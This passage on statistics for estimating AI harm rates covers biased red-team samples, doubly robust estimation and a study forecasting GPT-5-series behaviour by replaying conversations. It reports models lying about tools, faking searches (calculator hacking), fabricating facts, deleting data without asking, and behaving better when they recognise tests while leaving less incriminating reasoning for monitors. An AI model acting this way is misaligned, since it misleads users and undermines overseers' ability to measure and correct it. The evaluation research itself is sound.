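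$$\bar y_s-\theta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[S_Iy_I]-\mathbb{E}[S_I]\,\mathbb{E}[y_I]}{\mathbb{E}[S_I]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_I,y_I)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Since $S_I$ is 1 with probability $f$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation between being audited and being harmful, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $y$, we get

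$$\bar y_s-\theta=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma .$$

The formula requires only that the grades are correct and that every audited turn belongs to the population. It does not assume random sampling or any model of harm.

In the example, $f$ is 0.001, the square root is 31.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.085. A correlation of 0.005 therefore produces an error of 1.3 percentage points, so the sample average would be about 2.1% instead of 0.73%. Under simple random sampling, the correlation is zero on average and its magnitude is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.001, which gives the standard error of 0.27 points.

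With a correlation of only 0.005 between harm and auditing, harmful turns are still 2.9 times as likely to be audited as harmless ones. The team audits so few turns, and so few turns are harmful, that the correlation stays small even when harmful turns are much more likely to be audited. The red team's raw rate of 5.7% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.018.

Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a random sample gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

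$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.005, the 1,000 audits are about as accurate as a random sample of 40. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger sample narrows the usual interval and so makes people surer of a wrong answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes the paradox to error bars that count sampling error instead of total error.

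More audits don't necessarily reduce the bias. If the correlation stayed at 0.005, 10,000 audits would cut the error to 0.42 points, which is still five times the standard error of a random sample of that size. But if testers kept picking harmful turns 2.9 times as often, the correlation would rise to 0.016 and the error would stay at 1.3 points. The second case is more realistic for a team that keeps working the same way.

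*Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* (Meng, 2022) applies the identity to weighted estimates. The correlation is then between the outcome and each unit's weight (zero if the unit isn't sampled), and Kish's effective sample size replaces $n$. When harmful turns are twice as likely to be picked within every cell, weighting by traffic lowers the correlation from 0.036 to 0.0013. It also lowers the effective sample size from 1,000 to 245, which increases the error caused by the remaining correlation. The weighted estimate is 1.43%, which is 0.70 points above the true rate of 0.73%.

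### A simulation with biased selection

Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of biased selection on PRISM, the collection of chatbot responses that participants rated from 1 to 100. They sampled the responses participants had preferred at 0.54 times the rate of those they had rejected, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was sampled had a magnitude of 0.029. They chose this strength of bias to match a typical opt-in online panel.

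The sampling rates and the gap of almost 28 points between ratings of preferred and rejected responses imply that the estimates were roughly three and a half points too low. Kawano and colleagues found that the bias persisted as the sample grew, while coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. A rough calculation based on the standard errors from their random samples puts coverage near 70% with a tenth of the responses rated and near 45% with a fifth.

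Prediction-powered inference didn't solve the problem, because the sample it used to correct the judge had too many rejected responses. The judge's own gap of about 5 points between the two groups could explain less than a fifth of the bias.

PRISM records which responses participants preferred, so an evaluator could remove the bias completely by weighting the sample on that characteristic. The simulation is therefore milder than a case where the sample is selected on the outcome itself, which leaves no recorded characteristic to weight by.

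### Other false assumptions

The same kind of calculation works for other mistakes. The table gives one invented case of each, and the paragraphs below explain the numbers.

| False assumption | Estimate | Truth | Do more audits of the same kind help? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ignores the outcome within cells | 1.43% | 0.73% | No | Random audits from the log |
| The cells include every characteristic that matters | 1.81% | 0.73% | No | Comparing the audits with the log on the missing characteristic |
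| The traffic shares are up to date | 0.73% | 0.83% | No | A new count of the log |
| The linking model predicts a product's rate well | 5.8% | 10% | Yes | A gap between the direct and modelled estimates |
| An empty cell resembles the cells around it | 1.4% | 30% | No | Audits in that cell |

Suppose the omitted characteristic is conversation length, and the tenth of ordinary turns that come late in long conversations fail 3.2% of the time, while the rest fail 0.2% of the time. If half of the red team's audits of ordinary turns come from late in long conversations, the expected failure rate among them is 1.7% instead of 0.5%, and the overall estimate rises to 1.81%. A team that tests only short conversations would instead underestimate the overall rate, at 0.46%. The bias depends on the product of how unevenly the team sampled the characteristic and how much the characteristic changes the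 failure rate. An evaluator who has recorded conversation length can check both factors and then use length to help define the cells.

Outdated traffic shares cause less error here. If security and chemistry grew from 1% of traffic to 2%, mostly at the expense of ordinary tasks, the true rate would be about 0.83%. But the number of harmful security turns would double, which matters more to someone worried about misuse than a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the overall rate. Recounting the log would correct the shares without any new audits.

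Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another textbook chapter, distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, from concept drift, in which the same input leads to a different result. Concept drift can occur when the model or its system prompt is updated, or when the model behaves differently under testing. Reweighting by new traffic shares can't correct for concept drift, because the failure rates within cells have changed. The evaluator has to collect new audits under the new conditions or estimate statistically how those rates changed.

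The linking model is the exception in the table because its influence fades as data accumulate. In the earlier shrinkage example, where the regression predicts a 4% failure rate for a product whose true rate is 10%, the bias falls from 4.2 percentage points with 100 audits of the product to 1.1 with 1,000 and 0.1 with 10,000. Kawano and colleagues note more generally that a wrong linking model causes the most error in the smallest domains, where estimates also rely on it most.

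For the empty cell discussed earlier, plain security requests outside English, the regression predicted about 20 harmful turns. If the model's safeguards barely work in those languages and the true rate is 30%, the cell contains 360 harmful turns. The overall estimate of 0.64% would then be only 0.03 percentage points too low, but the true number of harmful security turns would be more than twice the estimate. Kawano and colleagues say it is still an open question when such predictions are reliable.

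### Two chances to be right

An evaluator can correct a biased sample by modelling which turns enter it or by modelling which turns fail. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. Let $\hat\pi(x_i)$ be the estimated chance that a turn with characteristics $x_i$ enters the sample, and $m(x_i)$ its predicted chance of failure. The estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{DR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m(x_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i\,\bigl(y_i-m(x_i)\bigr)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}.$$

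This is the difference estimator from earlier, with estimated selection chances in place of known ones. If $\pi_i$ is the true chance of selection, replacing $S_i$ with its expected value and subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi(x_i)}-1\right)\bigl(y_i-m(x_i)\bigr).$$

If the selection model is right, the first factor is zero for every turn. If the outcome model is right, the second factor averages zero among turns with the same characteristics, so the sum is zero as long as selection depends only on those characteristics. Meng explains this property by describing the remaining bias as a correlation between the errors of the two models, which is zero when either error is constant.

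In the long-conversation example, the true failure rate for ordinary turns is 0.5%. Long conversations contain a tenth of the turns but supply half of the audits. Suppose the selection model wrongly treats all ordinary turns as equally likely to be picked, and the outcome model predicts a failure rate of 2.4% for long conversations instead of the correct 3.2%.

| | Right selection model | Wrong selection model |
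|---|---|---|
| Right outcome model | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Wrong outcome model | 0.50% | 0.82% |

When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than an estimate from one of them alone. The outcome model alone would give 0.42%, which is closer to the truth than the doubly robust estimate of 0.82%, because the doubly robust correction gives too much weight to the conversations where the outcome model errs.

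Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the idea to human ratings of chatbots. Their raters differed from the target population, rated different kinds of conversation and sometimes dropped out. To help predict the missing ratings, the researchers used "persona" ratings, which a language model gives while playing a person with stated characteristics such as age and race.

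They tested the method on simulated data and on two datasets built partly from real conversations. In the PRISM version, the biased sample came from conversations on controversial topics, the target was conversations on topics users chose themselves, and GPT-5's ratings stood in for human ones. The DICES version used real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. Its biased sample contained conversations with one type of harm, while the target contained conversations with several. The table averages the results over many levels of bias and of persona-rating quality.

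| Method | PRISM: average error (1–100 scale) | PRISM: coverage of 95% intervals | DICES: average error (1–4 scale) | DICES: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the biased ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Regression alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
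| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The last two rows use the same formula. The standard version separately estimates how the populations differ and how likely dropping out is, then divides one by the other. When the inputs are text, small errors in the denominator can make the ratio very unstable. The better version learns the ratio in one step.

Even the better version had coverage below 95% on real human ratings. Its intervals reached the stated coverage on PRISM and DICES when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. On DICES, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5's persona ratings and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini's. Large differences between the two populations also reduced coverage. Weak correlation and large population differences both make the models harder to fit, and the theory requires the product of the models' errors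 to shrink quickly as the sample grows.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same characteristics would, on average, rate the same content equally in both populations, and leave violations of this to future work. A red team violates the corresponding assumption when its choice of turns depends on whether they are harmful. If harmful turns are twice as likely to be picked within every cell, a model fitted to the audits overestimates failure rates, and a selection model based on the cells doesn't account for this difference in selection. Both models are then wrong for the same reason, and the doubly robust estimate is again 1.43%.

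The bias vanishes if either model is right, but Meng shows that it also vanishes if both are wrong in unrelated ways. Meng suggests using the estimated chance of selection as a predictor in the outcome model to make related errors less likely, but warns that finding no correlation between the errors among sampled units is weak evidence that there is none among unsampled units.

### Should evaluators insist on probability samples?

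Statisticians disagree about how far such corrections can go. In 2026, the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* published a debate on whether non-probability samples are the future of surveys. Li-Chun Zhang, arguing against, says that the central problem is how units entered the sample, and that better information about the population doesn't remove it. Even with a complete register of everyone's characteristics, the evaluator would have to judge, for each new question, whether those characteristics explain the selection. The evaluator doesn't need to make that judgement with a probability sample, whatever the question.

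Kawano and colleagues take the same position on AI evaluation. They point out that human graders often see conversations because of a complaint or an automatic flag, so the graded conversations aren't a probability sample. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt of methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from selected questions. None of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset when the model being evaluated was more accurate than the models used to build the predictor, as new models often are.

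Changbao Wu, arguing in favour, replies that a true probability sample is rare in practice. Response rates have fallen, costs have risen and lists of the population have gaps, so a survey that starts with random selection also needs models. Wu still thinks any defensible analysis needs reliable information about the target population, which a few good probability surveys can supply. Meng likewise treats probability sampling as an aspiration instead of the only acceptable method.

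Zhang answers that the same adjustments can be applied to a probability sample with missing responses. Zhang adds that studies comparing the two have so far found a greater risk of bias in carefully built non-probability samples than in probability samples with low response rates.

Wu's practical objection is weaker for a provider with access to its own logs. Logged turns have no nonresponse, so apart from privacy exclusions and grading errors, the provider can carry out the sampling design as planned. An outside evaluator usually has no logs to sample from. A red team's results may be its only evidence, which leaves it to choose between a raw rate and a modelled one.

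In the running example, the modelled rate is much better than the raw rate even when its main assumption fails, since 1.43% is far closer to 0.73% than 10.5% is. But in Guerdan and colleagues' PRISM test, weighting alone did much worse than the plain average, with an average error of 25 points compared with 1.3. Unlike Hájek's formula, theirs doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, which may account for much of that error. A modelled estimate deserves more trust than a raw rate when the correction uses characteristics known to differ between the audits and the traffic, and the evaluator reports how the result changes if the assumptions fail.

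### How strong must the selection be to change the decision?

A sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no selection on the outcome with a range of possible strengths. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate in a cell gives

$$p=\frac{q}{q+k(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the failure rate among the cell's audits. The evaluator applies this to every cell and then weights by traffic as usual. The table starts from the red team's actual results and assumes the same $k$ in every cell.

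| Harmful turns' chance of selection, relative to harmless ones ($k$) | Overall rate | Rate in security and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 0.73% | 10.0% |
| 1.2 | 0.61% | 8.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.49% | 6.9% |
| 1.8 | 0.41% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.37% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 3.6% |

Values below 1 are also possible, because a team that focuses on blunt requests, which the model usually refuses, may miss the subtler ones that succeed.

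Suppose the developer will delay a release if more than 0.5% of all turns are harmful, and will restrict answers on security and chemistry if more than 5% of turns on those subjects are harmful. If harmful and harmless turns were equally likely to be picked, the estimates exceed both thresholds. If harmful turns were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked, which is plausible for a red team, the overall estimate no longer justifies a delay. The case for delay was already weak because it depends heavily on one ordinary failure.

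For a single cell and a limit $c$, the selection needed to reverse the decision is a ratio of odds:

$$k^{*}=\frac{q/(1-q)}{c/(1-c)} .$$

For security and chemistry, $k^{*}$ is 2.1. Fifty failures in 500 audits give a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 13%, and using the lower end reduces $k^{*}$ to 1.5. An evaluator should report both values of $k^{*}$, since selection and sampling error can act in the same direction.

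The audits can't give a plausible range for $k$, but earlier work might. Meng gives the example of a similar earlier survey in which one answer was 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as the other, and allows a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for the new survey. With that range, the overall rate would lie between 0.41% and 0.61%, which spans the developer's limit. The rate for security and chemistry would lie between 5.8% and 8.5%, so the decision to restrict those answers would stand if sampling error were small.

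Martinez, West and Andridge, writing in the same issue of *The Survey Statistician*, review a method that uses information about the whole population to limit the possible bias. The evaluator combines the recorded characteristics into a single prediction $x$ of the outcome, such as a severity score based on a judge's grades. A parameter $\phi$ describes the selection. At $\phi=0$ it depends only on the prediction, and at $\phi=1$ only on the outcome. If $r$ is the correlation between prediction and outcome in the sample, the bias of the sample average, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

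$$\frac{\phi+(1-\phi)\,r}{\phi\,r+(1-\phi)}\cdot\frac{\bar x_s-\bar x_U}{s_x},$$

where $\bar x_s$ and $\bar x_U$ are the average predictions in the sample and the population, and $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the predictions in the sample. Nothing in the sample can determine $\phi$, so they recommend reporting the result at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the audited turns score 0.3 standard deviations higher than the whole log. With a correlation of 0.6, the estimated bias is 0.18, 0.30 or 0.50 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.09, 0.30 or 1.00, a range too wide to be very useful. Martinez and colleagues therefore want a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4. For yes-or-no outcomes, a related version assumes an unobserved continuous score behind each answer.

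The formula gives an estimated bias of zero for every value of $\phi$ if the audits and the log have the same average prediction. It can therefore miss bias in red teaming, where a team might match its audits to the log on the judge's scores but favour harmful turns that the judge misses.

A small random audit can measure the red team's selection bias directly where failures are common. A random sample of 300 security and chemistry turns from the log should contain about 30 failures if the selection was fair, and about 15 if it was biased enough to reverse the decision. A sample of 300 ordinary turns should contain one or two failures if the selection was fair, and about one if harmful turns were twice as likely to be picked. Those counts are too close to tell apart, so the evaluator would still have to assume a value of $k$ for ordinary turns, which contribute most of the harm.

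## Forecast rates compared with rates after release

An evaluator can check an estimated rate by recording it before a model's release and then measuring the rate in actual use. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind so far, covering four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They call their method deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

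The method starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model. The evaluator draws user turns uniformly at random and keeps each conversation up to that turn. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the evaluator adds any that matter to the list. The evaluator then finalises the grading instructions, grades every reply and records the share that shows each behaviour. These shares are the forecasts. After release, the same graders run on real conversations with the new model.

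$r_c(X\to Y)$ is the rate of behaviour $c$ when model $X$ continues conversations sampled from users of model $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ is the rate when $X$ is in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is $r_c(5.4\to5.2)$, because its predecessor in the study was GPT-5.2. This forecast would equal $r_c(5.4)$, apart from sampling error, if users brought the same conversations to both models and the simulated model worked under the same conditions as the released one.

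The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 behaviours, eleven of which were kinds of unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded all the replies.

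Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first keeps each rate at its level for the previous model. The second is based on failure rates on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, so they resemble a red-team sample. To convert these failure rates into rates in use, the researchers fitted a line on a log scale for each behaviour, using three earlier models. This correction is much cruder than post-stratification, so its results are weak evidence of how well a carefully reweighted red-team sample would do.

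### How close the forecasts came

The table lists some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 turns. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
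| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was good at predicting whether unsafe content would become more or less common. The challenging prompts cover nine kinds of content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three changes of model. In 13 of them, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because none of the models produced extremist content in response to those prompts. Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

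Most of these comparisons are retrospective. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were fixed before the researchers saw the outcomes. Those forecasts cover four of the 13 large changes, and simulation got all four right.

Across 60 pairings of a behaviour with a release, forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

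The correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, and the previous model's rates have a correlation of 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 with either predictor.

### The preregistered test against no change

Williams and colleagues had registered a test of whether simulation would beat the assumption of no change. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability $p$ and the behaviour occurs in a share $q$ of turns, its score is

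$$-\left[q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$ in a one-sided test).

This score depends mostly on common behaviours. For small rates, the penalty for a wrong forecast is about $q\log(q/p)-q+p$. The forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low and the one for fabricated facts only 2.5 times too low, but the penalty for the second error is about 40 times as large. The average would have favoured simulation if fabricated facts had been left out, while leaving out lying about tools would have made simulation's deficit two and a half times as large. The failed test is therefore weak evidence that simulation is worse than assuming no change, but the study has no registered result showing that it is better.

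Simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting those behaviours afterwards also favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them.

The comparison with challenging prompts depends on the version of the forecasts. The researchers registered the first version on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

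| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | $p=0.64$ | $p=0.13$ |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | $p=0.20$ | $p=0.006$ |
| Corrected after outcomes seen | $p=0.66$ | $p=0.047$ |

The last row corrects two mistakes that had favoured simulation, one in the estimates from challenging prompts and one in a rate copied from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues therefore don't treat the final comparison with challenging prompts as confirmatory. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

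### Changed conversations and an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. The researchers separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

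$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)} .$$

The first factor compares different sets of conversations, keeping the model and the simulation the same. The second compares simulation with real use, on conversations from the same model's users. If one factor is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the simulation must have made it at least eight times too low.

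Chance can't explain that error. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases. The 95% interval for three cases runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below the 35.2 observed. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves users. They have since changed this.

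An evaluator can measure the second factor before release by simulating a model already in use and comparing the result with that model's real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check might still miss an error that affects only the new model, such as a failure involving a tool that the old model used differently.

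In the same card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the rates after release, because it had improved its simulation in the meantime. It therefore lost a second chance to test the method. A developer could avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the old procedure and running it once more after release.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Faithful simulation is hardest for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. An evaluator can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. This second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

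They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With all these aids, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. It would pick a perfect imitation 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the figure was 42%.

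The GPT-5.6 card also contains a rough check on the forecasts. Simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff using the model for real work. However, this was an easier test than forecasting from a predecessor's traffic alone, because some of the conversations in the simulation came from an earlier version of the same model.

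### Drift in use between sampling and release

Traffic changes during a release, which can change how often a behaviour occurs. For GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues compared how much each behaviour's weekly rate varied within a release with how much its rate changed from one release to the next. The median variation was larger within a release. The change between releases was larger only for the most changeable quarter of cases. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the models' standing instructions rather than from changes in what users ask.

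The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes and rare topics, but after this result they suggested using the most recent traffic. An evaluator could keep the long period and weight its topics by their recent shares, as in post-stratification. That would correct for a known change in the mix of topics, but not for requests that become common only because the new model can handle them. The study covers several similar models released over seven months, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do.

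The simulation replaces only the last reply in each old conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the old model. A new model might have replied differently several turns earlier, and the user might have reacted differently. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Models that recognise a test

The estimators in earlier sections correct for how turns are sampled, but they all assume that a sampled turn has the same outcome in the evaluation as in use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, this assumption fails, and even a random choice of prompts gives a biased estimate. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that awareness of being evaluated had influenced the results of some alignment tests.

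To see how large the bias could be, let $a$ be the share of turns that the model takes for tests, let $\theta_0$ be its harm rate on the other turns, and suppose that its harm rate on supposed tests is only $g\,\theta_0$. The overall rate is then

$$\theta_0\left[1-a(1-g)\right].$$

Suppose the model in the running example takes 5.4% of real turns for tests and does harm a tenth as often on those turns. If the true rate in use is 0.73%, then $\theta_0$, the rate on turns it doesn't take for tests, is about 0.77%. An evaluation with the right mix of topics would give a rate of 0.08% if the model took 99% of its turns for tests, and 0.73%, the same as in use, if it took 5.1% of them for tests.

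The recognition rates in this example are close to those that Williams and colleagues measured. They gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One monitor checked for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and another for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or overseen.

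| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is being tested for alignment | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | about 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 62% to 76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

The first column shows what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices unprompted, so using it as $a$ gives roughly a worst case. All the simulated rates were slightly lower than the real ones. In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and that such surprises are less common in simulation.

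Similar averages don't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because recognition matters only on turns where the model would otherwise do harm. In the running example, these are 0.73% of turns. If the model recognised the simulation on all of these turns and no others, the average recognition rate would rise by less than a percentage point. A stronger check would compare recognition in simulated and real conversations separately for risky topics.

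OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results for a newer model. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on how often a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one, which was 42.6% of the time.

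Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks on which either model voiced suspicion changed the difference only slightly, to 57%. This check can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. In its own tests, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

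### The same judge before and after release

Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecasts and the outcomes. This makes the two comparable, but it means the study tests forecasts of how often the graders will flag a reply, not of how often the model misbehaves. They had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but comparing one set of grades with another can't reveal a mistake that affects both.

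The judge in the running example flags 1.65% of turns when the true rate is 0.73%. If the true rate stayed the same after release, the forecast would look perfect even though it was more than twice the true rate. If the true rate doubled to 1.46%, the flagged share would rise only to 2.30%, a factor of 1.4. A constant false-positive rate therefore makes any relative change look smaller. It also raises the correlation between forecasts and outcomes if some behaviours have more false positives than others.

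The judge's accuracy can also differ between models. The graders for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour read the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Misbehaviour that the monitor missed could therefore explain some of the fall from 73 flags to 34. OpenAI also acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that the judge for fabricated facts has lower precision than others. Fabricated facts were the behaviour that most influenced the result of the preregistered test.

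Human audits of both simulated and real replies would separate errors in the forecast from errors in the judge, using the corrections described earlier. For rare behaviours, checking the flagged replies would take little work, but finding the cases that the judge missed would take a lot, because a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about once in 10,000 random replies.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

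Outside evaluators can't sample a developer's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

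With an average error of 2.44, forecasts can distinguish behaviours that occur once in 1,000 turns from those that occur once in 100,000, but they can't show whether a new model has doubled the rate of one behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and rates in use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in use.

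The errors were largest for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% contain only a greeting. However, Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, so old conversations can sometimes bring out a new model's failures.

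Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 in the first study and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the second, which covered more models. For concealing uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. The models in these tests still ran with OpenAI's own safety systems in place. An outsider using a public API might get different behaviour, which would add error that neither study measured.

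Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to another OpenAI model as judge left the ranking almost unchanged, but the second judge could share the first one's bias. The ranking also agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, for the 11 models that both covered. This agreement supports the order of the models but not their rates, which can't be checked because no other developer has published real rates.

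### New and rare behaviours

Replaying ordinary traffic can also reveal behaviours nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit would have detected it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would detect others.

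They also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To turn this into an upper bound, they assumed that the audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. A behaviour with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing any of ten such behaviours is at most 5%. The bound is therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a single behaviour that the audit never misses.

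OpenAI puts the lowest rate these forecasts can estimate at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled ordinary traffic uniformly and left stratified oversampling of risky conversations to future work. Their results therefore support random sampling from a developer's logs, but the researchers did not test whether weighting can produce an accurate forecast from a sample that deliberately overrepresents risky conversations.
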